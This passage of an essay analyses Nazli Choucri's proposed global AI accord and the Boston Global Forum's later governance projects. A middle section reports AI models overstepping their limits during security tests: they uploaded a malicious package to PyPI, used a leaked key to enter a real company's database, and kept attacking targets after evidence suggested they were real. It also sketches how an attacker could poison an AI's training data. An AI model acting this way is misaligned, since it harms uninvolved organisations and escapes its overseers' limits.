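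- *Ethics in AI*, a global system that would build on precepts common to different cultures.

The fifth principle is probably a miscount. In *Framework for AI Global Accord*, a later selection from the chapter, Choucri still announced five principles but listed the same four. When the Boston Global Forum adapted her text in *Shared Framework for Global Governance AI Assistants and ChatGPT* (2023), it credited her and corrected the number to four.

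The precautionary principle matters most for safety, and Choucri's version of it is weak. In her account it "does not impede innovation" and "does not push for regulation". Suppose a company wants to release a system that might help attackers shut down a power grid, though nobody can yet show that it would. A strict precautionary rule would make the company wait until it had good evidence of safety. Choucri's wording would only require it to proceed with "care and caution", and the company could decide what that means. Her preamble is firmer and requires all advances in AI to adhere to the principle. But she did not specify how serious a harm must be for the principle to apply, or who has to prove what.

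The rest of the preamble consists of assumptions for the signatories to share. The signatories would protect human rights everywhere, give responsibilities as much attention as rights, and start a worldwide education programme because countries' AI skills differ so much. They would also accept that a lack of guidelines could lead to chaos and that national authorities would carry out all the measures.

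### Between unrestricted use and a total ban

Choucri took a middle course. She wrote that the international community does not accept the unrestricted use of AI and that a total ban "may be unreasonable at this point". Her alternative was a set of duties, many of them from the contract:

- *Individuals* have rights over their data, to education, to take part in AI policy, and to avoid "digital damages". They must not use malware or spread misinformation.
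- *Governments* must carry out the policies and standards that the international community adopts, educate all citizens and design incentives for responsible use.
- *States working together* should support common AI policies, protect human rights, combat misinformation and create a worldwide alliance for digital governance.
- *The UN and other international organisations* should lay the legal foundations for managing AI and bring together those willing to build international judicial systems for it.
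- *Businesses* should allow independent audits, adopt common standards with penalties for noncompliance, and support systems of sanctions.
- *Civil society* should monitor governments and firms and enable data cooperatives.

These groups do not match her list of required participants. That list of six includes AI innovators and ethics analysts, but neither has its own section. The UN's duties also include two projects tied to the Forum that government negotiators would surely remove first, a "Global Enlightenment Prize" for the UN's centenary and support for AIWS City.

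The bigger weakness is that, although nearly everything in AI policy lies between no restrictions and a total ban, Choucri did not sort uses of AI by how dangerous they are. The European Commission had just sorted them this way in its proposed AI Act, which would ban a few uses, including social scoring, regulate high-risk ones heavily and leave the rest mostly alone. Participants in the September conference also favoured a risk-based approach, according to Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum. Choucri's framework does not mention autonomous weapons, although a ban on them had been the boldest proposal in the 2018 model. Dropping the ban made the accord easier to sign but left it without the clearest prohibition in the Forum's earlier work.

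A "support system" would put the accord into practice. It includes a code of ethics for developers and users, monitoring of how governments, companies and individuals perform with AI, and certification for AI assistants. A multidisciplinary scientific committee would review new developments and help set directives for safe use. The committee is the most promising part of the design because it would apply the precautionary principle, but the framework does not require a company to wait for its opinion.

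### Who would enforce it

The framework seems inconsistent on enforcement. National authorities are to take all the measures, but a "World Alliance for Digital Governance" is to be the global authority that enforces the accord. Businesses face penalties and must support sanctions, yet near the end Choucri asked "Whom to punish?" and wrote that punishments "do not work", because large technology firms are very powerful and many are bigger than most countries.

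Penalties and national implementation can go together, because a treaty can oblige states to pass laws and penalise companies at home. The remark about punishments is harder to reconcile, but her text contains a reply. She regarded consensus as "often a necessary precursor" to managing change, and the immediate next step was to build broad support before anyone negotiated terms. On this reading, punishment fails when one government tries it alone, and sanctions come later, once enough states and firms have agreed on the rules. She also pointed out that countries have a good record of agreeing on standards and certification. Requiring a company to obtain a certificate before it can sell its product may well work better than fining it afterwards.

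The reply still leaves out how the accord would move from the first stage to the second. A very powerful company can join the consensus, help write mild rules and oppose the sanctions when they come. The framework has no date or threshold at which voluntary support becomes an obligation. In her later selection from the chapter, Choucri left out each actor's duties, including the penalties, and the passage on punishments, but kept the global enforcing authority.

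Paul Nemitz, the European Commission adviser who had worked on the Forum's legal concepts, took a different view at the September conference. He led the subcommittee on the accord, and Choucri was a member. In his paper for it, he argued that more than 80 catalogues of AI ethics had not produced legal certainty, and that companies that ignore voluntary codes gain an advantage over those that follow them. He wanted a binding agreement that legislatures would ratify, with reporting, dispute settlement and, under certain conditions, direct enforcement against companies. He even suggested exploring a role for the UN Security Council. His design deals with enforcement much better than Choucri's, but it would require far more of governments. Nemitz thought that even China and Russia might join, because every government has an interest in keeping AI governable.

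The same conference set up the Global Alliance for Digital Governance. Its name resembles that of Choucri's enforcing authority, but the alliance is much weaker. Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland (2023) described it in *Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI ‘Bill Of Rights’ Must Be Global* as "not an organization, but rather, a network for sharing resources". They listed Choucri's four principles as its core without naming her.

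By the end of 2021 Choucri wanted something more definite. At a Forum symposium on 12 December she suggested nominating an international team to negotiate an accord or treaty, and persuading a group of developed and developing countries to promote it. Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action of Global Law* (2022) also records her proposal to use the UN's Summit of the Future, then due in 2023, to get a decision to work towards an accord or at least investigate one.

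### What exists now

Governments have since created institutions that resemble parts of her plan. At the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, promising to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel of 40 experts looks much like Choucri's scientific committee, but it only assesses evidence and cannot issue directives. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, as she wanted, but it can't make binding rules.

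The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest match to the accord as a whole. The treaty is grounded in human rights, countries outside Europe can join it, and states carry it out through their own laws, with no global enforcing authority. It lets each state choose how to address the risks from private companies, where Choucri's framework would have gone further, at least on paper.

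No document shows that her work influenced any of these. The Council of Europe's committee had studied the need for a treaty before her chapter appeared. Its chair, Gregor Strojin, took part in the September 2021 conference, so there was contact, but Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum treat the convention as already under way. Their report also supported the UN secretary-general's proposal for a Global Digital Compact three months before Choucri spoke about the summit, so she was backing a process that the UN had already begun.

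The UN has not created the convention or specialised agency that the social contract called for. The agency may have been a bad idea. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argued that a single body could not deal well with such varied problems or with members whose political values differ so much, and preferred AI programmes within existing UN agencies. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions, which is what has emerged so far.

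### The C20 communiqué

According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the 2023 C20 summit in India recognised both the social contract and AIWS. The C20 is the group through which civil society organisations advise the G20, so its recognition does not amount to recognition by the G20's governments.

In the one relevant sentence of its communiqué, issued in Jaipur on 31 July, C20 (2023) called for "a new social contract" that would bring together and protect an "Artificial Intelligence World Society". The communiqué does not mention the Forum, the Social Contract for the AI Age or any of its provisions, and calling for a new contract is different from recognising one that had existed for three years.

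Still, "Artificial Intelligence World Society" is too unusual a phrase to be a coincidence. Nguyen gave a keynote speech about the AIWS model at the summit, according to Boston Global Forum's *The C20 Communique* (2023). The policy pack from C20 (2023) lists Ramu Damodaran, who had worked with Nguyen on *Remaking the World*, as a member of the international advisory committee. One of them probably got the phrase into the text. The C20's more specific requests on AI came from its working group on technology, which wanted international rules on liability for harm and norms against misuse in safety-critical systems. The policy pack's summary of the group's work does not mention AIWS or a social contract.

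## Choucri's speeches and the Forum's new direction, 2023–2026

After the accord, Choucri's main statements on AI were two speeches at Harvard and a short commentary between them. In these she said more about what is wrong than about what to do. Over the same years the Forum took up new projects, and she had no visible part in most of them.

The first speech, on 2 November 2023, was partly a tribute to Dukakis, whose 90th birthday the Forum was celebrating. According to Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri* (2023), she returned to the three "spaces" of her research and said that very few people can see how they connect. Citing the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, she then said that about 74 countries had formal AI policies. These policies have a common core, but there are some outliers, and she asked whether the world should ignore them or integrate them.

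The question matters for Choucri's accord because she wanted to base it on common ground. Negotiators who kept only what most of the 74 policies share would lose rules that just a few countries had adopted, some of which might be the best. If one country bans its police from using face recognition, it may be overcautious or it may be ahead of the others. Choucri asked for closer analysis of the policies but did not suggest how to tell these cases apart.

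### The co-evolution dilemma

The title of Choucri's book with David Clark refers to the dilemma that cyberspace and international relations shape each other but change at different speeds. In *Power and governance in the age of AI*, a commentary for New America, Choucri (2024) explained why this matters for AI.

Cyberspace develops faster than the treaties, laws and agencies that states rely on. Governments have written new rules and adapted old laws, but they have not caught up. Neither the internet nor the system of sovereign states has a central authority. Large technology companies fill the gap because they can do things that states can't. People come to accept the companies' authority, and the companies make rules in their own interests while answering to nobody. A social network uses this kind of power when it suspends a president's account, for example.

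Choucri expected AI to make the problem much worse. AI was spreading everywhere, more like a household appliance than critical infrastructure, and open models let even lone inventors experiment almost without restriction. She thought neither a pause in development nor rules for particular uses came close to solving this. At a minimum, she wanted the most powerful companies to propose basic protocols for accountability and transparency, which the public would then review.

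This proposal is surprisingly mild given the problem. If the problem is that private companies write the rules, asking them to write the first draft of more rules gives them a further advantage. Public review could correct the draft, but she didn't specify who would conduct the review or what would happen if the public rejected a protocol. Her accord had at least called for independent audits and penalties.

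Events in June 2026 partly contradict her picture of states as weak. The US government barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. According to Boston Global Forum's *When a Nation Restricts a Model*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide. A government can evidently still overrule a leading AI company. But one government's order cut off users in every country, and no international body had a say, which fits the other half of her argument.

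### The address of November 2025

Choucri gave a broader account of AI governance at Harvard on 4 November 2025. The Boston Global Forum's *Governance, Security, and Alignment* (2025) summarises the talk. The Forum also posted a video, but apparently no transcript, so most of the wording below is the Forum's and only a few phrases are certainly hers.

She began by distinguishing "AI for governance" from "governance of AI". The first means using AI to run public services and deal with citizens, which she thought was advancing quickly and, in many ways, working well. The second means controlling AI itself, which she considered far harder. Nearly everyone agrees that AI needs guardrails, but governments and large companies disagree about what the guardrails should be, how they should work and who should set them.

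The distinction is useful, but its two sides overlap. A ministry that uses AI to decide on benefits needs rules for that system from the first day, and the 2018 AI-Government plan was weaker for having so few. The summary also gives no evidence for her view that AI in government is going well.

She next discussed cybersecurity, the "elephant in the room". People understand fairly well that AI can help defend computer networks, but they know much less about how a cyberattack could compromise the AI itself. For example, if a tax office used AI to flag suspicious returns, an attacker could secretly alter the training data so that the system ignored a certain kind of fraud. Officials might not notice for years, because the system would still catch other kinds.

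*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from her own university, gives her some support. It collects the risks described in existing classifications of AI risk, and its 2025 version has 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Only 37% of the documents cover attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security, while 57% cover the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Attacks on AI systems still account for 7% of all the risks in the database, more than most subjects, so the documents that cover them tend to list many.

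### Is malice the main problem?

Choucri then said she was surprised by a finding from recent MIT research on "digital harms". Large-scale harm increasingly comes from automated processes, computers amplifying risks, and the ways systems represent human behaviour. Human malice also causes harm, but it is not the main source.

The Forum does not name the research. The most likely source is the AI Risk Repository, which comes from MIT and reports something similar, but this is a guess. If the guess is right, the claim is stronger than the numbers support. In the first version of the database, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management, documents attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By the 2025 version, the figures were nearly equal, at 41% and 39%, with the rest unclear or due to something else. Intentional and unintentional risks were also almost equal, at 34% and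 35%.

None of these figures measures malice directly. Slattery and colleagues counted a risk as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, even if an AI system is pursuing it. A human can also cause harm by mistake. The study's category for malicious actors and misuse is closer to what Choucri meant, and it holds 16% of the risks. That figure undercounts malicious risks because attacks on AI systems are in another category, but it suggests that malice is a minority concern in this literature.

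A bigger problem is that the database counts risks people have written about, not harms that have happened, so a risk that appears in forty documents may never have hurt anyone. The same project, the MIT AI Risk Repository, also tracks reported incidents. Its *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportion of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, as has the proportion attributed to humans. This trend goes against Choucri's claim about malice, although a rising share need not be a majority, and news reports probably cover frauds and deepfakes more than slow, systemic harm. Her claim is still best treated as unproven.

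Her weaker claim, that AI can do serious harm without anyone meaning it to, is much easier to defend. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four occasions when its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

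In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

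The partner had made a mistake, Anthropic had failed to catch it, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode with clearer hints that the target was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

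This is a good example of harm without malice, though people had told the models to attack a fictional target, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The damage was also small compared with the systemic harm Choucri had in mind, where a system spreads errors or bias further than any individual criminal could.

### Whose intention?

Choucri's third subject was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She considered ethics important but insufficient, and saw alignment as the central task. She said that if it succeeded, "a major dilemma would be lifted".

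The Anthropic incidents show why she put intention ahead of instructions. The testers intended the models to attack only the simulated targets, but they did not specify in their instructions which systems were off limits, and the models pursued the task as written. A model that understood the testers' intention would have stopped once it had good reason to think that a target was real.

But "human intention" implies that people all want the same thing. Suppose a fraudster asks an AI system to write convincing letters from a bank. A system perfectly aligned with its user's intention would write them. To refuse, it would have to give more weight to someone else's intention, such as the company's or the public's, and that choice requires ethics or law. Choucri didn't propose dropping ethics, so she could accept this. But solving alignment in her sense would resolve less of the dilemma than she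 suggested, because people would still have to decide whose intentions an AI should serve.

Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* recounts a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Better AI alignment could not have settled the dispute, since both sides knew what they wanted. The Forum agreed with Anthropic's two limits but argued that no company should have a veto over defence policy. It wanted the government to write the same limits into every contract. That would work only if the government were willing to limit itself, and the dispute had started because the government objected to those limits.

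At the end of her talk, Choucri called AI geopolitics "one of the greatest dilemmas now" and said that geopolitics might undermine the goals the Forum had presented that day. She did not go on to say that if each great power builds AI that faithfully serves that power's intentions, the rival systems could all be well aligned and still be dangerous to one another. Nguyen (2026) later made part of this point in *Who May Command?*, an essay for risk managers, writing that "Human control is not the same as human freedom."

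### Government around the clock and digital assets

The Forum had meanwhile returned to AI in government. In *AIWS Government 24/7 and Boston Areti AI (BAI)*, Dukakis, Moreno and Nakayama (2024) proposed a national government that operates every hour of the year. Elisabeth Moreno is a former French minister and Yasuhide Nakayama a former Japanese state minister. Alex Pentland and Nguyen advised them. Choucri is not among the authors or advisers, although she had co-written the 2018 paper on AI-Government.

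The new plan includes a promise not to cut staff. Employees would work in shifts, supported by AI agents. If the same staff also cover nights and weekends, fewer will be on duty at any given time, so the AI will have to do more of the work. The stranger second half of the proposal is Boston Areti AI, which would assist leaders, learn from "extraordinary leaders and influential individuals" and preserve their legacies. Somebody would have to choose these people, and in a government that relied on the system, that choice would shape the advice later leaders receive.

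The Forum next turned to finance. Weldon (2025), in *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance*, lists an AI-Finance Platform, a Global Blockchain Network, an Ethical Finance Charter and an AIWS Bank among its new projects. In December the Forum released standards for digital assets created by people, AI systems or both. Boston Global Forum (2025) describes a board that would certify the assets, audit them and enforce compliance. The timetable puts recognition by the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 in 2027–2028 and a global ledger in 2028.

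To get a certificate, an asset must advance human dignity, cultural preservation, "social harmony" and peace. An excellent film satirizing a government might fail the social harmony requirement. Choucri gave her November 2025 address at a conference on these standards, but none of the points in the Forum's summary is about digital assets, so we can't tell from her presence whether she supports the standards.

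### Trust ratings and declarations

In 2026 nearly everything the Forum produced had "trust" in its name. The most concrete project was the AIWS Trust Rating, which would score AI systems from 0 to 100 on criteria such as safety, transparency, bias, privacy and readiness for incidents, convert the score to a grade from A to F, and flag unacceptable risks. This is an improvement on the 2018 ethics index, which had no scale.

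The rating is part of a larger plan that the Forum published on 15 March. Under Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), systems, institutions and countries would receive scores, and a country's score would affect whether it could join a "Trusted Order" with portable "Trust Passports". Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Information Trust Standards* describes a first pilot in Hanoi, a passport crossing a border and a government citing the standards in law, but states that "None of that has happened yet."

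Choucri's only documented connection with the Forum's work in 2026 is in the March white paper. It lists her as one of 17 members of the AIWS Standards Board, responsible for the international side of the Trusted Order, and credits her scholarship with helping to explain why AI governance can't be purely domestic. This doesn't show that she wrote any of the paper or agrees with it. She isn't listed in the programme for the Harvard conference on 1 May where the Forum presented the plan (Boston Global Forum, *America at 250*, 2026).

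That conference produced the Beacon Declaration. According to Boston Global Forum's *Beacon Declaration and Process for the AI Age* (2026), the Forum provides the strategy, standards and values, and its partners "implement in alignment". The partners therefore join a plan the Forum has already written, whereas Choucri's accord called on governments, companies and civil society to find common ground.

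The Boston Declaration is a separate text, which the Forum and AIWS proclaimed on 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Its main principle, "Human-in-Command", is that final judgement and moral responsibility belong to human beings. The dates are easy to confuse because the Forum posted a notice on 8 March, nearly eight weeks before the May conference, that described the conference in the past tense and reported that its leaders had adopted a "Boston Declaration on America at 250".

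### An American gatekeeper

*From Ankara to Boston*, an unsigned essay published by the Michael Dukakis Institute after the NATO summit in Ankara that July, breaks most sharply with Choucri's accord. It argues that a technology as dangerous as frontier AI "must have a gatekeeper" and that the United States is the best one available. Two American companies build the most capable models, and Washington decides which allies may use them. After the June restrictions, Washington widened access to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. The essay describes this as prudence first and partnership afterwards, and calls European hopes of independence a mistake.

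There is a serious case for this. If a model can find and exploit security flaws better than most experts, releasing it everywhere would be reckless. A worldwide accord would take years to negotiate, while a national government can at least act now. In her own account of the co-evolution dilemma, Choucri says that international institutions are too slow.

The essay's argument is weak where it infers everyone else's safety from America's constitution, because elections and courts restrain the US government mainly on behalf of Americans. If a hospital in Lisbon loses access to a model, its staff can't vote against the decision. Choucri's accord would give every country a place in making the rules and have a worldwide alliance enforce them, whereas under the essay's proposal one country would control access and others would be expected to follow out of confidence in it.

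It is also doubtful that one country can control access for long. The Boston Global Forum itself observed, in commenting on the June restrictions, that rival states had responded quickly and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had gained ground. The essay is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's image of itself. Less than a year earlier, Nakayama had told Weldon that the Forum was "not aligned with any specific nation or ideology".

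No evidence connects Choucri with the essay. She came closest to giving a view on the matter at the end of her 2024 commentary, where she called AI a global issue that the world must address as one.

### From principles to monitoring

The break-ins of that summer pushed the Forum in a more practical direction. In August the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Summer Of Rogue AI* conceded that a principle can't inspect an AI agent or stop one that exceeds its authority. Monitoring, not declarations, had caught the incidents it discussed. The Forum therefore planned a shared record of serious AI failures and a platform to help people supervise AI systems and shut them down. Both would address problems Choucri had raised the previous November, although the Institute doesn't mention her.

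On 27 September the Forum and AIWS founded the AIWS Trust Observatory, which is to issue warnings about dangerous uses of AI power and keep a register of the safety promises companies and governments make. The Michael Dukakis Institute describes it as an independent body that cannot be funded by anyone it observes. The Observatory is one of the Forum's better ideas. Comparing a company's promises with its conduct doesn't require a treaty or a government's permission, and it would give the public some of the accountability Choucri asked for in 2024.

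The Observatory's independence has an obvious weak point, however. It will have to judge companies whose leaders have received awards, though not funding, from its parent organisation. In 2026 the Forum also honoured fifty "America 250: AI Pioneers", including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Observatory's first quarterly report is due at the end of January 2027.
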